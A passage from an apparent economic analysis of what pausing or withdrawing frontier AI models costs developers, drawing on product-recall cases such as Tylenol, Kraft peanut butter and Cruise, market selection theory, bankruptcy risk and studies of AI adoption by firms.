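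### Dates that nobody outside can check

Every measure so far depends on when a pause began and ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October after the September pause. An analyst who used the disclosure date as the end of the pause would have counted 33 days instead of 11, including three weeks in which OpenAI was training normally. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had looked at OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the security fixes the company said it had made.

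Anthropic's delay is even harder to date, because it is measured from a November start that existed only in the company's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now spend the time on later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replies that an insider would expose a sham. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less plausible if the schedule was always likely to slip by a few weeks.

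Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked in September for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His concern was safety, but verified training dates would also help measure the effects of a pause. The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to let in could record each planned training date in advance and later confirm what happened.

Companies also choose when to pause. Anthropic announced its delay while it had a strong model on sale, and it had held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A third-place developer with only a year's money left would probably lose more from the same six-week delay, and so would be less likely to pause. Cost estimates based on voluntary pauses therefore tend to be too low for developers in general.

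### Data that would isolate the effect

The most useful records would be weekly spending by individual business customers that buy from several developers, including Google, for at least six months before and after a pause. An analyst could then compare work that depended on the delayed model with work that didn't. Suppose OpenAI paused training a coding model but not its image generator. If the same customers moved their coding to Google and kept buying images from OpenAI, the pause would be a likelier cause than a general loss of confidence in the company. A rival's new coding model could still produce the same pattern, so the analyst would need to compare several pauses, made while rivals were releasing different products. Following customers for long enough would also show whether their spending with the developer recovered, which decided the outcome for Alder.

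Pauses that an outsider imposes would help with the problem of timing. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) relays a report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Neither company chose the timing, but the request went to both, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other. It also concerns research with no obvious revenue to track.

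To measure how Amodei's essay affected share prices, an analyst would need the minute it appeared, trades before and after it, the movement of other AI stocks and an estimate of purchases by index funds. These data would separate the essay's effect from that of the day's other news, but they would not separate the effect of the delay from that of the proposed laws.

The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was far enough along to undergo internal tests, whereas a model that OpenAI would have trained during the 11 days of paused training in September never existed. OpenAI could therefore run GPT-6.1 on the benchmarks that customers follow and compare its scores with those of the models on sale in October. This would show how far the company let itself fall in the rankings, and it could use sales records from its earlier releases to estimate roughly how much such a gap affects revenue.

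## Checking whether customers return after a withdrawal

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models while they paused training. When a company withdraws a model, its customers have to find a replacement or go without. Companies in other industries have pulled products for weeks or months. Several won back most of their customers within about a year, but others never did. The initial fall in sales is a poor guide to whether customers will return.

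### How a short absence becomes a lasting loss

Changing supplier usually takes money, time or retraining, and economists call this a switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that switching costs can tie customers to an early choice even after another supplier becomes better. During a withdrawal, these costs at first discourage customers from leaving the absent firm, then discourage those who have left from coming back.

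Suppose going without Alder's dosing system costs a hospital $30,000 a month and moving to Birch's costs $50,000. If the hospital expects Alder's system back in a month, it waits. If it expects to be without the system for three months, waiting would cost $90,000, so it moves. Moving back would cost another $50,000, so the hospital will return only if it values Alder's system at least $50,000 more than Birch's.

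If moving cost only $1,000, the hospital would leave on the first day but return as soon as it preferred Alder again. If moving cost $200,000, it would wait out the three months. Alder does worst in between, where moving is cheap enough for customers to leave but too expensive for them to come back. The hospital's decision also depends on how long it expects to wait, so Alder benefits financially from giving a return date that customers believe.

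Some losses last even when customers can switch back for free, because people get used to a new brand, shops give the empty shelf space to other products, and rivals advertise. A software customer may also have rebuilt its own systems around a rival's product. *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness* (Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe, 2007) mentions that Virgin Cola doubled its market share in Belgium in one summer after a health scare forced Coca-Cola to withdraw 30 million cans and bottles in 1999.

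### Tylenol in 1982

In September 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, and seven people in the Chicago area died. One of them, 12-year-old Mary Kellerman, had woken on 29 September with a sore throat and a runny nose, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

Johnson & Johnson's headquarters heard about the deaths the next day, when a newspaper reporter called. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that managers first recalled a single production lot. Early on Friday, 1 October, they learned that a sixth victim's capsules had come from a different factory, in Texas. Poison could hardly have got into both factories, so the tampering must have happened in Chicago, but the company now had a second lot to recall.

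On Monday the chairman, James Burke, went to Washington wanting to recall all Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI advised against it because a recall would show the poisoner that he could force a large company to give in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought a recall might cause more anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA changed its mind and Johnson & Johnson recalled all 31 million bottles of Tylenol capsules. Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) says Burke prevailed over the government's advice, but in Moore's account the FDA agreed with him by the time he acted.

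The recall cost about $100 million before tax and $50 million after tax. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%. Ten weeks later the capsules began to reappear in triple-sealed packs. Johnson & Johnson gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, or $200 million if customers had redeemed them all, and its sales staff made a million visits to doctors and pharmacists. A year after the recall, Tylenol's share was back to nearly 29%.

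Time describes this as regaining more than 80% of the old share. For Alder, recovery was defined as the fraction of its loss that the firm regained. By that measure Tylenol recovered 79%, since it lost 28 percentage points and won back 22. This is almost exactly the invented figure that let Alder survive, but Tylenol's initial loss was enormous, while Alder's were small. Even after its recovery, Tylenol was about 24% smaller relative to its combined rivals than before the poisonings, and no firm could sustain such a loss every year.

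Tylenol had also been growing. Its managers had expected more than 50% of the market by 1986, and steady growth towards that would have given it nearly 39% by the autumn of 1983. Measured against that path, recovery was only about 69%. This may understate the recovery, though, because a thriving company's own forecast is probably optimistic.

Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson's shareholders still lost far more than the direct costs of the poisonings and the losses shared with other painkiller makers. He took this as evidence that a brand acts as a guarantee of quality and loses value when customers stop trusting it. Pearsall (2002), who revisited Mitchell's method, more cautiously describes the loss as at least partly a loss of brand value.

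Moore's figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Quarterly earnings dropped by 27 cents a share, from 78 to 51, and if the recall's after-tax cost of $50 million caused all of that drop, the company had about 185 million shares. The share price fell by $7 within a few days, which reduced the company's market value by about $1.3 billion, or 26 times the cost of the recall. The price then settled in the low $40s, compared with $46 before the poisonings, so some of the loss was temporary.

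This complicates the success story but doesn't refute it. Investors set that price before anybody knew whether customers would return, and they may have been too pessimistic. Or they may have foreseen that customers won back with coupons and advertising would be less profitable. Mitchell notes that Tylenol was the leading painkiller again by 1986, when another poisoning caused another significant fall in the share price. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling the capsules altogether.

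### What brought Tylenol's customers back

The poisoner was an outsider, and in a survey soon after the deaths, 87% of Tylenol users said that the maker was not responsible. Even so, 61% said they were unlikely to buy the Extra-Strength capsules again, and 50% said the same about the tablets, which nobody had poisoned. Their answers turned out to be poor predictions of their own behaviour. The president of the subsidiary complained at the time that consumer research "reflects attitudes and not behavior". A survey of an AI company's customers in the middle of a scare is likely to have the same problem.

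The sealed packs probably did more, because they gave people a visible reason to think that the danger had passed.

Rival products were close but imperfect substitutes for Tylenol. Anacin-3 and Datril had the same active ingredient, and the maker of Anacin-3 ran its factories around the clock to meet demand. But many people had first taken Tylenol in hospital or on a doctor's advice, and rivals couldn't match that in ten weeks. Johnson & Johnson also offered to exchange capsules for Tylenol tablets, so loyal customers didn't have to try another brand while the capsules were off the market.

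Finally, Johnson & Johnson could afford the recall, because Tylenol earned only 15% to 20% of the company's profits. Burke said the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company. One executive also estimated that Tylenol would still have led the market with half its former customers.

Tylenol is an awkward precedent for a firm that stops after a warning, because most of the damage to sales probably came from the deaths rather than the recall. Sales of Tylenol products fell by 80% at first, but the recall removed only 35% to 40% of the product line from shelves, so much of the loss must have been in products that customers could still buy but didn't want. A developer that withdraws a system before it hurts anybody wouldn't frighten customers nearly as much.

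### Recalls in larger numbers

Share prices have the same problem. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) used an event study, which compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return predicted from the whole market's movement. It estimated that a recall reduced a company's value by about twelve times the recall's direct cost. A re-examination with the same title (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) found much weaker evidence of a loss from car recalls.

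Even if the figure of twelve is right, it doesn't isolate the penalty for stopping. Investors also learn from a recall announcement that the product is defective, and the defect would eventually have hurt the company even if it had kept selling. To measure Alder's penalty, a researcher would need to compare firms that withdrew a suspect product with firms that had the same warning and kept selling.

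A case from Australia comes closer to isolating the effect of a product's absence from the market. In June 1996, health authorities linked a salmonella outbreak to peanut butter made by Kraft, and suppliers then told the company that contaminated peanuts had got into its Eta brand. Kraft withdrew Eta and, as a precaution, its main brand, which used different raw materials. Both were off the shelves for 21 weeks. During that time Sanitarium, their main rival, spent 36 times as much on advertising as before and tripled its sales.

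Van Heerde and colleagues analysed weekly sales at the leading supermarket chain in New South Wales. In the first four weeks after the brands returned, Eta sold 59% less than before the crisis and Kraft 29% less. Sales over a longer period look very different, as the following table shows. It gives averages for about 15 months before the withdrawal and three years after it, with shares calculated from the three brands' combined sales.

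| Brand | Weekly sales before | Weekly sales after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraft (withdrawn as a precaution) | 10,052 kg | 11,015 kg | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| Eta (contaminated) | 2,427 kg | 1,967 kg | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Sanitarium (stayed on sale) | 1,780 kg | 2,612 kg | 12.5% | 16.8% |

The precautionary withdrawal caused no lasting loss of market share for Kraft's main brand. Eta lost about a quarter of its share, nearly all of it to Sanitarium. Van Heerde and colleagues describe Sanitarium's sales as returning to their earlier level, but on these averages its sales were 47% higher than before.

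Eta's sales might have slipped over three years even without the salmonella contamination, because Kraft was a much stronger brand and the company raised Kraft's weekly advertising by about 70% while slightly cutting Eta's. One model forecast what each brand would have earned without the crisis. Revenue was 6% or 7% below that forecast in the first half of 1997 and within 2% of it for both brands in the second half.

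Despite its recovery, Kraft also suffered some damage of a kind that can leave a firm earning less even after it regains all of its market share. Before the crisis, a 10% increase in advertising eventually raised the main brand's sales by about 3.4%, but afterwards it raised them by only 2.4%. For Eta, the effect fell from 3.2% to something indistinguishable from zero. Kraft's customers also became more sensitive to price. After the crisis, a 1% price rise reduced the brand's sales by about 3% in the short run, whereas the researchers could detect no clear effect before.

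One case can't show what is typical. Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012), in *Rising From the Ashes*, studied 60 recalls of groceries and other everyday goods in Britain and the Netherlands between 2000 and 2007. They tracked the purchases of thousands of households from a year before each recall to a year after. Brands that raised their advertising relative to competitors did better afterwards. Advertising worked less well for companies that had admitted blame, and their customers became more sensitive to price.

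Admitting blame had no significant effect of its own on a brand's share, but it helped the whole product category, presumably because customers stopped suspecting the other brands. An AI developer that accepts responsibility for a fault could likewise help its rivals.

Cleeren and colleagues also found that the most loyal households reduced their purchases of the recalled brand most. This seems to contradict Johnson & Johnson's surveys, in which frequent users were the most willing to return. But some of this effect may be statistical, because a household that bought only Cadbury's chocolate one year is likely to buy a little less of it the next, even without a recall. The study had no unaffected control group, so it could not rule out this explanation.

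The sample of 60 recalls is also biased towards cases in which customers returned. The researchers dated the end of each crisis by the first purchase of the recalled product after it came back on sale, which excluded any product that never came back.

### Perrier, the Galaxy Note 7 and Cruise

Customers may be slow to return when the fault undermines their reason for buying the product, as happened with Perrier. In February 1990, after an American laboratory found traces of benzene in the mineral water, the company recalled 160 million bottles worldwide. It first blamed a cleaning error on one bottling line, then had to admit that it had failed to replace filters at the spring in France. Perrier had advertised its water as pure, and other bottled waters were easy to find. Its American sales stayed well below their old level for years, and Nestlé bought the company in 1992.

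Samsung recovered after permanently withdrawing its Galaxy Note 7 phone. The company recalled 2.5 million phones in 2016 because their batteries could catch fire, and then some of the replacements caught fire too. When Samsung discontinued the phone, it still didn't know what was causing the fires, and Fortune (2016) reported that it expected to lose a further $3.1 billion in profits. *Samsung Smartphone Sales Plummeted Worldwide Due to Galaxy Note 7* (Pressman, 2017) gives survey estimates that Samsung's share of phones costing $400 or more fell from 35% in August to 17% in December, while Apple's rose from 48% to 70%.

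Samsung's share of the whole smartphone market rose from 18.5% in the last quarter of 2016 to 26.1% in the next quarter, according to Fortune (2017). Part of that rise was seasonal, because Apple had a new iPhone on sale for the holidays. A year after the recall, Samsung was selling 19% more phones than in the same quarter of 2016 and had 22.3% of the market, according to Datamation, which used a different firm's figures.

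Samsung still had the Galaxy S7 to sell, just as Johnson & Johnson had Tylenol tablets. Samsung's US sales barely changed, although Kantar Worldpanel found that brand loyalty had fallen to 62% and that more than a third of S7 buyers that quarter chose the phone mainly because of a promotion. Samsung could also cover the cost of its mistake with profits from computer chips, which raised its overall quarterly profit by 50%, Fortune (2017) reported.

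Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the only one of these cases that involves AI. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the whole video of the crash, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide.

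In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then Waymo, its main rival, had opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

Cruise's case resembles the worst possible outcome for Alder only on the surface, because a regulator ordered the first stop and Cruise had lost the trust of the officials whose permission it needed to return. Waymo's position also differed from Birch's. Waymo kept its permits because its cars had done nothing comparable, so there is no sign that it gained by ignoring a warning. Customers could hardly have come back to Cruise in large numbers anyway, because it never restored a driverless service.

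### Signs to look for in AI services

In all of these cases, the firm did better if customers could switch to another of its products, if outsiders could see that it had fixed the fault, and if it had money from elsewhere. Six products are too few to show how much each factor matters, and the factors overlap, since Johnson & Johnson and Samsung were both rich and both had a second product to sell.

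An AI developer that withdraws its newest model because of a dangerous flaw can usually move customers to the previous one, provided that the older model doesn't share the flaw. This is cheaper than replacing 31 million bottles, and it keeps customers' accounts, data and working habits with the same company. The repair is harder to show than a seal on a bottle, because customers can't inspect a change to a model's training and would have to rely on outside evaluators.

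How quickly customers leave and return depends on how they use the model. A programmer who reaches several developers' models through one service, such as OpenRouter, may be able to switch by editing a line of code. The wide swings in OpenAI's share on OpenRouter suggest that customers who leave can come back. A hospital that must retest every dose calculation and retrain its staff is slower to leave and slower to return. After a withdrawal, a developer could therefore lose most of its programmer customers for a month and a few of its hospital customers for ten years.

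Easy switching helps a firm recover only if its product is still worth coming back to. Kraft's peanut butter was as good after 21 weeks as before, but an AI model withdrawn for that long would probably face newer rivals when it returned. Recovery rates from groceries therefore probably overstate how well an AI model would recover from a long withdrawal, though they may well understate its recovery from a withdrawal of a few days, particularly if nobody was hurt.

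To measure recovery, an analyst should record the firm's market share before the withdrawal, at its lowest point and at set dates for at least a year afterwards. An analyst who stopped measuring after four weeks would have concluded that Kraft's main brand had lost 29% of its sales. The analyst should also record discounts and extra advertising, because winning a customer back at half price is only a partial recovery.

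Counting customers isn't enough, since many businesses use more than one AI developer. A bank that sent all its work to Alder may add Birch during a withdrawal and then split the work evenly. Alder would still count the bank as a customer but would have lost half of the bank's spending. But the bank has now paid to connect to both systems, so it can move work back to Alder at very little cost. It will also hardly have to wait the next time Alder switches its system off.

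## Checking whether firms that fall behind disappear

A firm that has lost customers for good may still have years to copy its rival, improve its product or wait for the rival's luck to run out. Competition would shift decisions to careless firms much faster if firms that fell behind also closed. The largest AI developers have enough money to stay in second place for years, and when some smaller ones struggled, richer companies hired their staff.

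### The market selection hypothesis

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not behave as if they maximised profit. Milton Friedman used it in 1953 to defend economists' assumption that firms maximise profit, even though few managers calculate that way. He argued that a business that happens to behave like a profit maximiser prospers and expands, while any other business loses resources and "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*).

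*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this research, describes two ways losses can close a firm. A firm funded by its own past profits eventually uses them up, while one funded by investors closes when they refuse to provide more and the capital goes to its competitors instead. Friedman's exception for outside money is large in AI, where developers have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors.

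Three years before Friedman, Alchian (1950) made a more modest claim in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and that it earns them by being better than its actual rivals, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

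Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how little survival proves. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, so about a hundred people have been ahead for a decade through luck alone. We therefore can't credit a firm's survival to its policies without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took. The survival of the few companies now at the AI frontier is very weak evidence about whether their policies on stopping are sound.

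The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how a successful practice lasts inside a firm or spreads to others. Selection can favour a practice only if firms keep it long enough to grow or shrink because of it. Anthropic's original pledge to pause lasted less than three years, which left little time for the company to lose ground to competitors because of it.

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which the hypothesis holds. All firms have the same technology, prices are fixed, and profit maximisers take over because their retained earnings grow fastest. But Nelson and Winter cautioned that the most profitable habit can change with market conditions. Ignoring warnings might be profitable while hospitals still employ pharmacists who catch wrong doses, and become unprofitable once the pharmacists have gone. Blume and Easley describe their earlier finding that,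 when prices respond to which firms are growing, the market may never settle down and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

### Why the most profitable policy can end in bankruptcy

Dutta and Radner reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and its owner decides how much to keep as capital and how much to pay out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all payouts, with later ones counting for less. Each extra dollar kept in the firm earns less than the one before, so once capital reaches a certain level, the owner does better to pay out any further earnings.

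That policy caps the firm's reserve. A long enough run of losses could use up even a reserve at the cap, and over unlimited time such a run is almost certain. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average, and lets its reserve grow without limit, has a chance of surviving forever.

The difference can be large. If a firm starts with a reserve $y$, earns $m$ a year on average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and pays out a constant $d$ that is less than $m$, a standard formula for this kind of random process gives

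$$P(\text{the firm ever fails}) = e^{-2(m-d)y/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose Alder has $100 million in reserve and earns $30 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $50 million. If it pays out everything above $100 million, it goes bankrupt after about 11 years on average. If it pays out a steady $10 million a year and keeps the rest, it has a 20% chance of ever going bankrupt.

If stopping costs Alder $5 million a year, its chance of bankruptcy under the steady policy rises to 30%, but doubling the initial reserve would cut that to 9%. A large reserve can therefore protect Alder from much of the cost of caution. It would protect Birch just as well from the cost of an accident, so this result favours firms that keep large reserves, whether or not they are careful with AI.

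Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that keeps so much back can still attract investors, because only firms that can barely raise funding have to maximise profit. A firm with an unusually good project can pay investors the going rate and do what it likes with the surplus. For an AI developer, that could include paying for a pause. The firm has less freedom if competitors can copy the project immediately, or if shareholders can cheaply take over the firm and replace its managers.

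Having few competitors in a market weakens Friedman's argument in another way. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can gain a better chance of survival than its rivals by giving up some of its own profit to hurt them even more. For example, Birch could cut its prices below cost during the month when Alder's system is off. It would lose money on every hospital, but Alder might lose hospitals it would otherwise have won back.

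### Whether people with accurate beliefs end up with the money

Birch may ignore warnings because it believes that accidents are rarer than they are. Economists have studied, mostly in models of investors, whether markets take money away from people with mistaken beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that if all investors are equally patient, those who predict badly lose their wealth to those who predict well.

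*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that this holds generally in economies with complete markets, where people can buy a contract on any possible event. Which investors survive there depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their appetite for risk.

Suppose two investors bet every year on whether a hospital AI system will have a serious accident. One correctly believes the chance is 5%, while the other, an optimist, believes it is 1%. Each divides their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the chances they assign them. The ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the optimist's falls by about 4% in a year without an accident and is multiplied by five in a year with one. If they start out equal, the accurate investor has 40% of their combined wealth after ten years without an accident, but 78% if there is an accident in one of those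 years.

Blume and Easley show that the market selection hypothesis can fail when markets are incomplete. In one example from their survey, optimists bid up an asset's price so far that better-informed investors sensibly save less and spend more now. As a result, the better-informed investors eventually lose nearly all their wealth to the optimists.

Markets for AI risk are far from complete. A hospital that believes Alder's warning can't easily bet on an accident at Birch. If Birch's shares trade on an exchange, an investor can bet against them, but the price also depends on Birch's sales, interest rates and the popularity of AI stocks. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that no bet can pay in the worst case, because Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. So the theorems give little reason to expect markets to move money towards people who judge these risks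 correctly.

### What decides which producers close

Firms that fall behind close in ordinary industries, but what counts as falling behind depends on how economists measure productivity. Most data show a factory's revenue, not how many units it made. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker per hour and sells them at $1 each, while another makes 100 and sells them at $1.30. The second bakery brings in $130 per worker-hour and the first brings in $120, so the second looks more productive even though it makes fewer loaves per hour of work.

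Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more with the same resources tended to charge less, while those facing stronger demand tended to charge more. Revenue-based measures mixed these two effects together, so earlier work had underestimated how strongly efficiency and demand each affect survival.

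Stopping can hurt Alder in both ways, since checking warnings and idling computers raise its costs, and being unavailable reduces demand. But a producer can survive being less efficient if customers like its product enough. Revenue alone doesn't show which problem an AI developer has, so an analyst should compare what the developer spends to reach a given level of capability with what customers will pay for that capability.

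Selection also varies in strength. In Holm's Danish figures, it mattered much more around the 2008 financial crisis than in the years just before, so weak firms may survive in good times and shrink or close in bad ones. If so, the AI boom may be sustaining developers that would fail once investors provided less money.

### Banks before and after 2008

The crisis also tested whether a rare disaster removes firms that took too much risk. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, looked like a great success until 2007. Its assets had grown more than sixfold in nine years, largely because it financed long-term mortgages by borrowing for short periods from other financial institutions. Those institutions stopped lending to it in August 2007, and savers queued to withdraw their money the next month. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, and its shareholders got nothing.

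Other risky firms had different fates. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. Citigroup, which had also lost heavily on such securities, received $45 billion in government capital and remained one of the largest American banks.

Some of the more cautious banks gained from the crisis. JPMorgan had bought fewer of the worst mortgage securities than many of its rivals, and in 2008 it took over Bear Stearns and the banking business of Washington Mutual. But Lloyds TSB, a British bank with a reputation for caution, took over its troubled rival HBOS, whose losses were so large that Lloyds needed a government rescue too.

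These well-known cases show that growth before a disaster can reflect hidden risk, and that a government can decide which risk-takers survive it. They don't show how often fast-growing banks failed. Finding that out would require a list, compiled before the crisis, of every bank's growth and risks, and a record of what happened to each bank.

A rescue can reverse the long-run result for Alder and Birch. With 80% recovery, Alder did slightly better only because Birch lost half its customers after each accident. If a rescue limits Birch's loss to 20% of its customers, Birch shrinks by 1.1% a year on average while Alder shrinks by 2%. Birch then does better in the long run, even though it has as many accidents and injures as many patients as it would without the rescue.

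### How long a frontier developer could last

Anthropic could survive a fairly expensive mistake. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, equal to 93% of all the capital it had ever raised, according to Mowshowitz's account of its S-1 on thezvi. It lost more than $80 billion in the first half of the year, but $72 billion of that came from accounting adjustments as the company's value rose. Over the same period it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

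Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at about $67 billion a year. If a pause permanently cut that by 5%, the company would lose about $3.4 billion a year, which its June cash could cover for nearly 40 years.

Losing most of its customers would be more serious, because Anthropic has committed to buying computing power for years ahead. A Wall Street Journal report quoted on thezvi puts these commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and Anthropic can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so with no revenue the June cash would last two to three years. Mowshowitz himself puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. If they covered the same period, the cash would last 14 to 20 months.

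These rough estimates leave out wages, any money from Anthropic's November share sale, and the likelihood that the payments start small and grow. Still, a company that can easily afford a six-week pause can be quite exposed to a long withdrawal of its main product. An analyst should therefore compare a developer's cash with the bills it can't avoid, and ask how those bills would change if it stopped selling.

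Anthropic's suppliers might help in a crisis. Google and Amazon own shares in the company, which has agreed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing. If Anthropic closed, they would lose an investment and a huge customer, so they have a reason to rescue it whether it got into trouble by shutting down its AI systems or by failing to do so.

Other shareholders have little power to prevent Anthropic from pausing. The founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the company can't dilute it by issuing more ordinary shares. Investors who dislike a pause can sell, but they can't vote the founders out. This largely removes the takeover threat that Dutta and Radner thought might discipline managers. The founders' control protects them equally if they decide not to pause.

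Some developers have a parent company instead of a large reserve. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising profits, so a bad year for their models doesn't necessarily threaten the business. But a parent company can lose patience and withdraw funding, as General Motors did with Cruise while it was still selling millions of cars.

### Falling behind without leaving

OpenAI's experience in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a large developer can fall behind, survive and recover. Its coding tool, Codex, disappointed after its public launch in May 2025, and large numbers of software engineers chose Anthropic's Claude Code. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, some large investors complained about how much cash OpenAI was burning, while others hedged by investing in Anthropic. The private-equity company Blackstone turned OpenAI down and chose Anthropic as its partner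 in a new business.

This is the movement of capital that Friedman described, but it did not close OpenAI. An investor who owns part of both companies also has less to gain if either fails. By July 2026 OpenAI had a popular new model, and by September it was ahead of Anthropic on OpenRouter.

While it was behind, OpenAI copied the leader. It changed Codex to work more like Claude Code, and its executives released GPT-5.2 in December over the objections of employees who wanted more time to improve it. Alchian expected managers who can't tell which policy is best to imitate firms that are visibly doing well, and he thought many conventional business rules had begun as such imitations.

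Imitation can spread caution as well as carelessness. If the market leader stops when it gets a warning and still makes money, others may decide that they can afford to stop too. But firms can more easily copy a rival's product or release schedule than its private decisions about danger. The employees who objected to the GPT-5.2 release wanted a better product, not necessarily a safer one. Even so, a company that overrules such objections in order to catch up may also find it harder to delay a release for safety.

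OpenAI seems to have lost some influence within the industry. By March 2026 its employees were asking a senior executive why Anthropic, a much smaller company, kept setting the technical and cultural agenda while OpenAI reacted. But Sam Altman still had access to policymakers after OpenAI fell behind in revenue. According to Mint, he went to Washington in July, when the company was trying to regain its lead, to show officials and lawmakers a new model while they were debating regulation.

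OpenAI started from a much stronger position than most developers. It was famous, and ChatGPT recently passed a billion weekly users. A developer with 3% of the market might find it much harder to get a meeting. To test this, an analyst could record who sits on standards committees, whom officials consult before writing rules, and whose safety practices other companies adopt. The analyst could then check whether a developer appears in these records less often after its market share falls.

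### When a richer company takes over

Smaller developers can stop building frontier models without closing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the AI start-up Inflection, and most of its staff. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier to build its own large models. It stayed in business but turned to selling AI tools to companies. Later in 2024 Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI.

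Counting only bankruptcies would miss all three cases. For decisions about dangerous models, it is more important to know when a developer last trained a model near the frontier and where the people who ran that work went. They may gain influence at a richer company, or somebody else may now decide whether to stop.

Nothing suggests that any of these start-ups fell behind because it had stopped an AI system. But a takeover can change the average willingness to stop an AI system in a market much faster than a gradual loss of customers can. Two warnings lowered the average in Alder and Birch's market only to about 42%. If Birch then bought Alder and applied its own policy everywhere, the average would fall to 10% at once, even if every hospital kept the system it already used. If Alder bought Birch and did the same, the average would rise to 90%.

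## Comparing organisations that use AI with those that go without

A bank that uses AI to assess loans can switch it off after a warning, but it then has to compete with banks that keep using it. If organisations do much worse without AI, competition will favour users who never switch it off, whatever its effect on developers. Firms that invest in AI have grown faster than others, but researchers disagree about whether AI made them more productive. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, programmers there lost little output. An organisation that has reorganised its work around AI would probably lose more.

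### Better firms adopt first

A simple comparison of firms with and without AI is misleading, because the two groups differed before any firm adopted AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), which covers about 23,600 firms, found that those that had employed AI staff were larger and more profitable than the rest. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found in *Who Adopts AI?* (2026) that size and good digital infrastructure also predict which Danish firms adopt AI. A large, profitable firm would probably outgrow a small, struggling one even if neither used AI.

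In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared factories in US Census Bureau data for 2021. Factories that used more AI seemed to produce more value, but the link became too weak to distinguish from zero once the researchers adjusted for size and industry. It turned negative when they also adjusted for management, the workforce and the value of each factory's equipment.

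### Growth without a clear gain in productivity

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses employees' CVs to work out what share of staff at publicly traded American companies were AI specialists. It then compares the change in each company's share between 2010 and 2018 with the company's growth. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 19.5% higher sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value.

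They also tested whether growth had led to AI investment rather than the reverse. Companies that invested had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their growth picked up only two or three years afterwards. Some companies had long hired from universities strong in AI research, which later made it easier to recruit specialists. The extra AI investment that came from this advantage also predicted growth.

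An extra 19.5% in sales over eight years is about 2.2% a year. A company one standard deviation behind would therefore lose relative size about as fast as Alder did when it stopped once a year and won back 80% of its lost customers. But that company would go without the AI all year, while Alder stopped for a month.

Industries that invested more in AI grew faster overall, so companies using AI didn't necessarily grow at their competitors' expense. A company without AI could fall behind even if its sales didn't shrink. But the gains were much stronger among companies that were already large, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated.

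Babina and colleagues found no gain in productivity among companies that used AI. These companies grew by developing more products and hiring more people, while their sales per worker stayed about the same.

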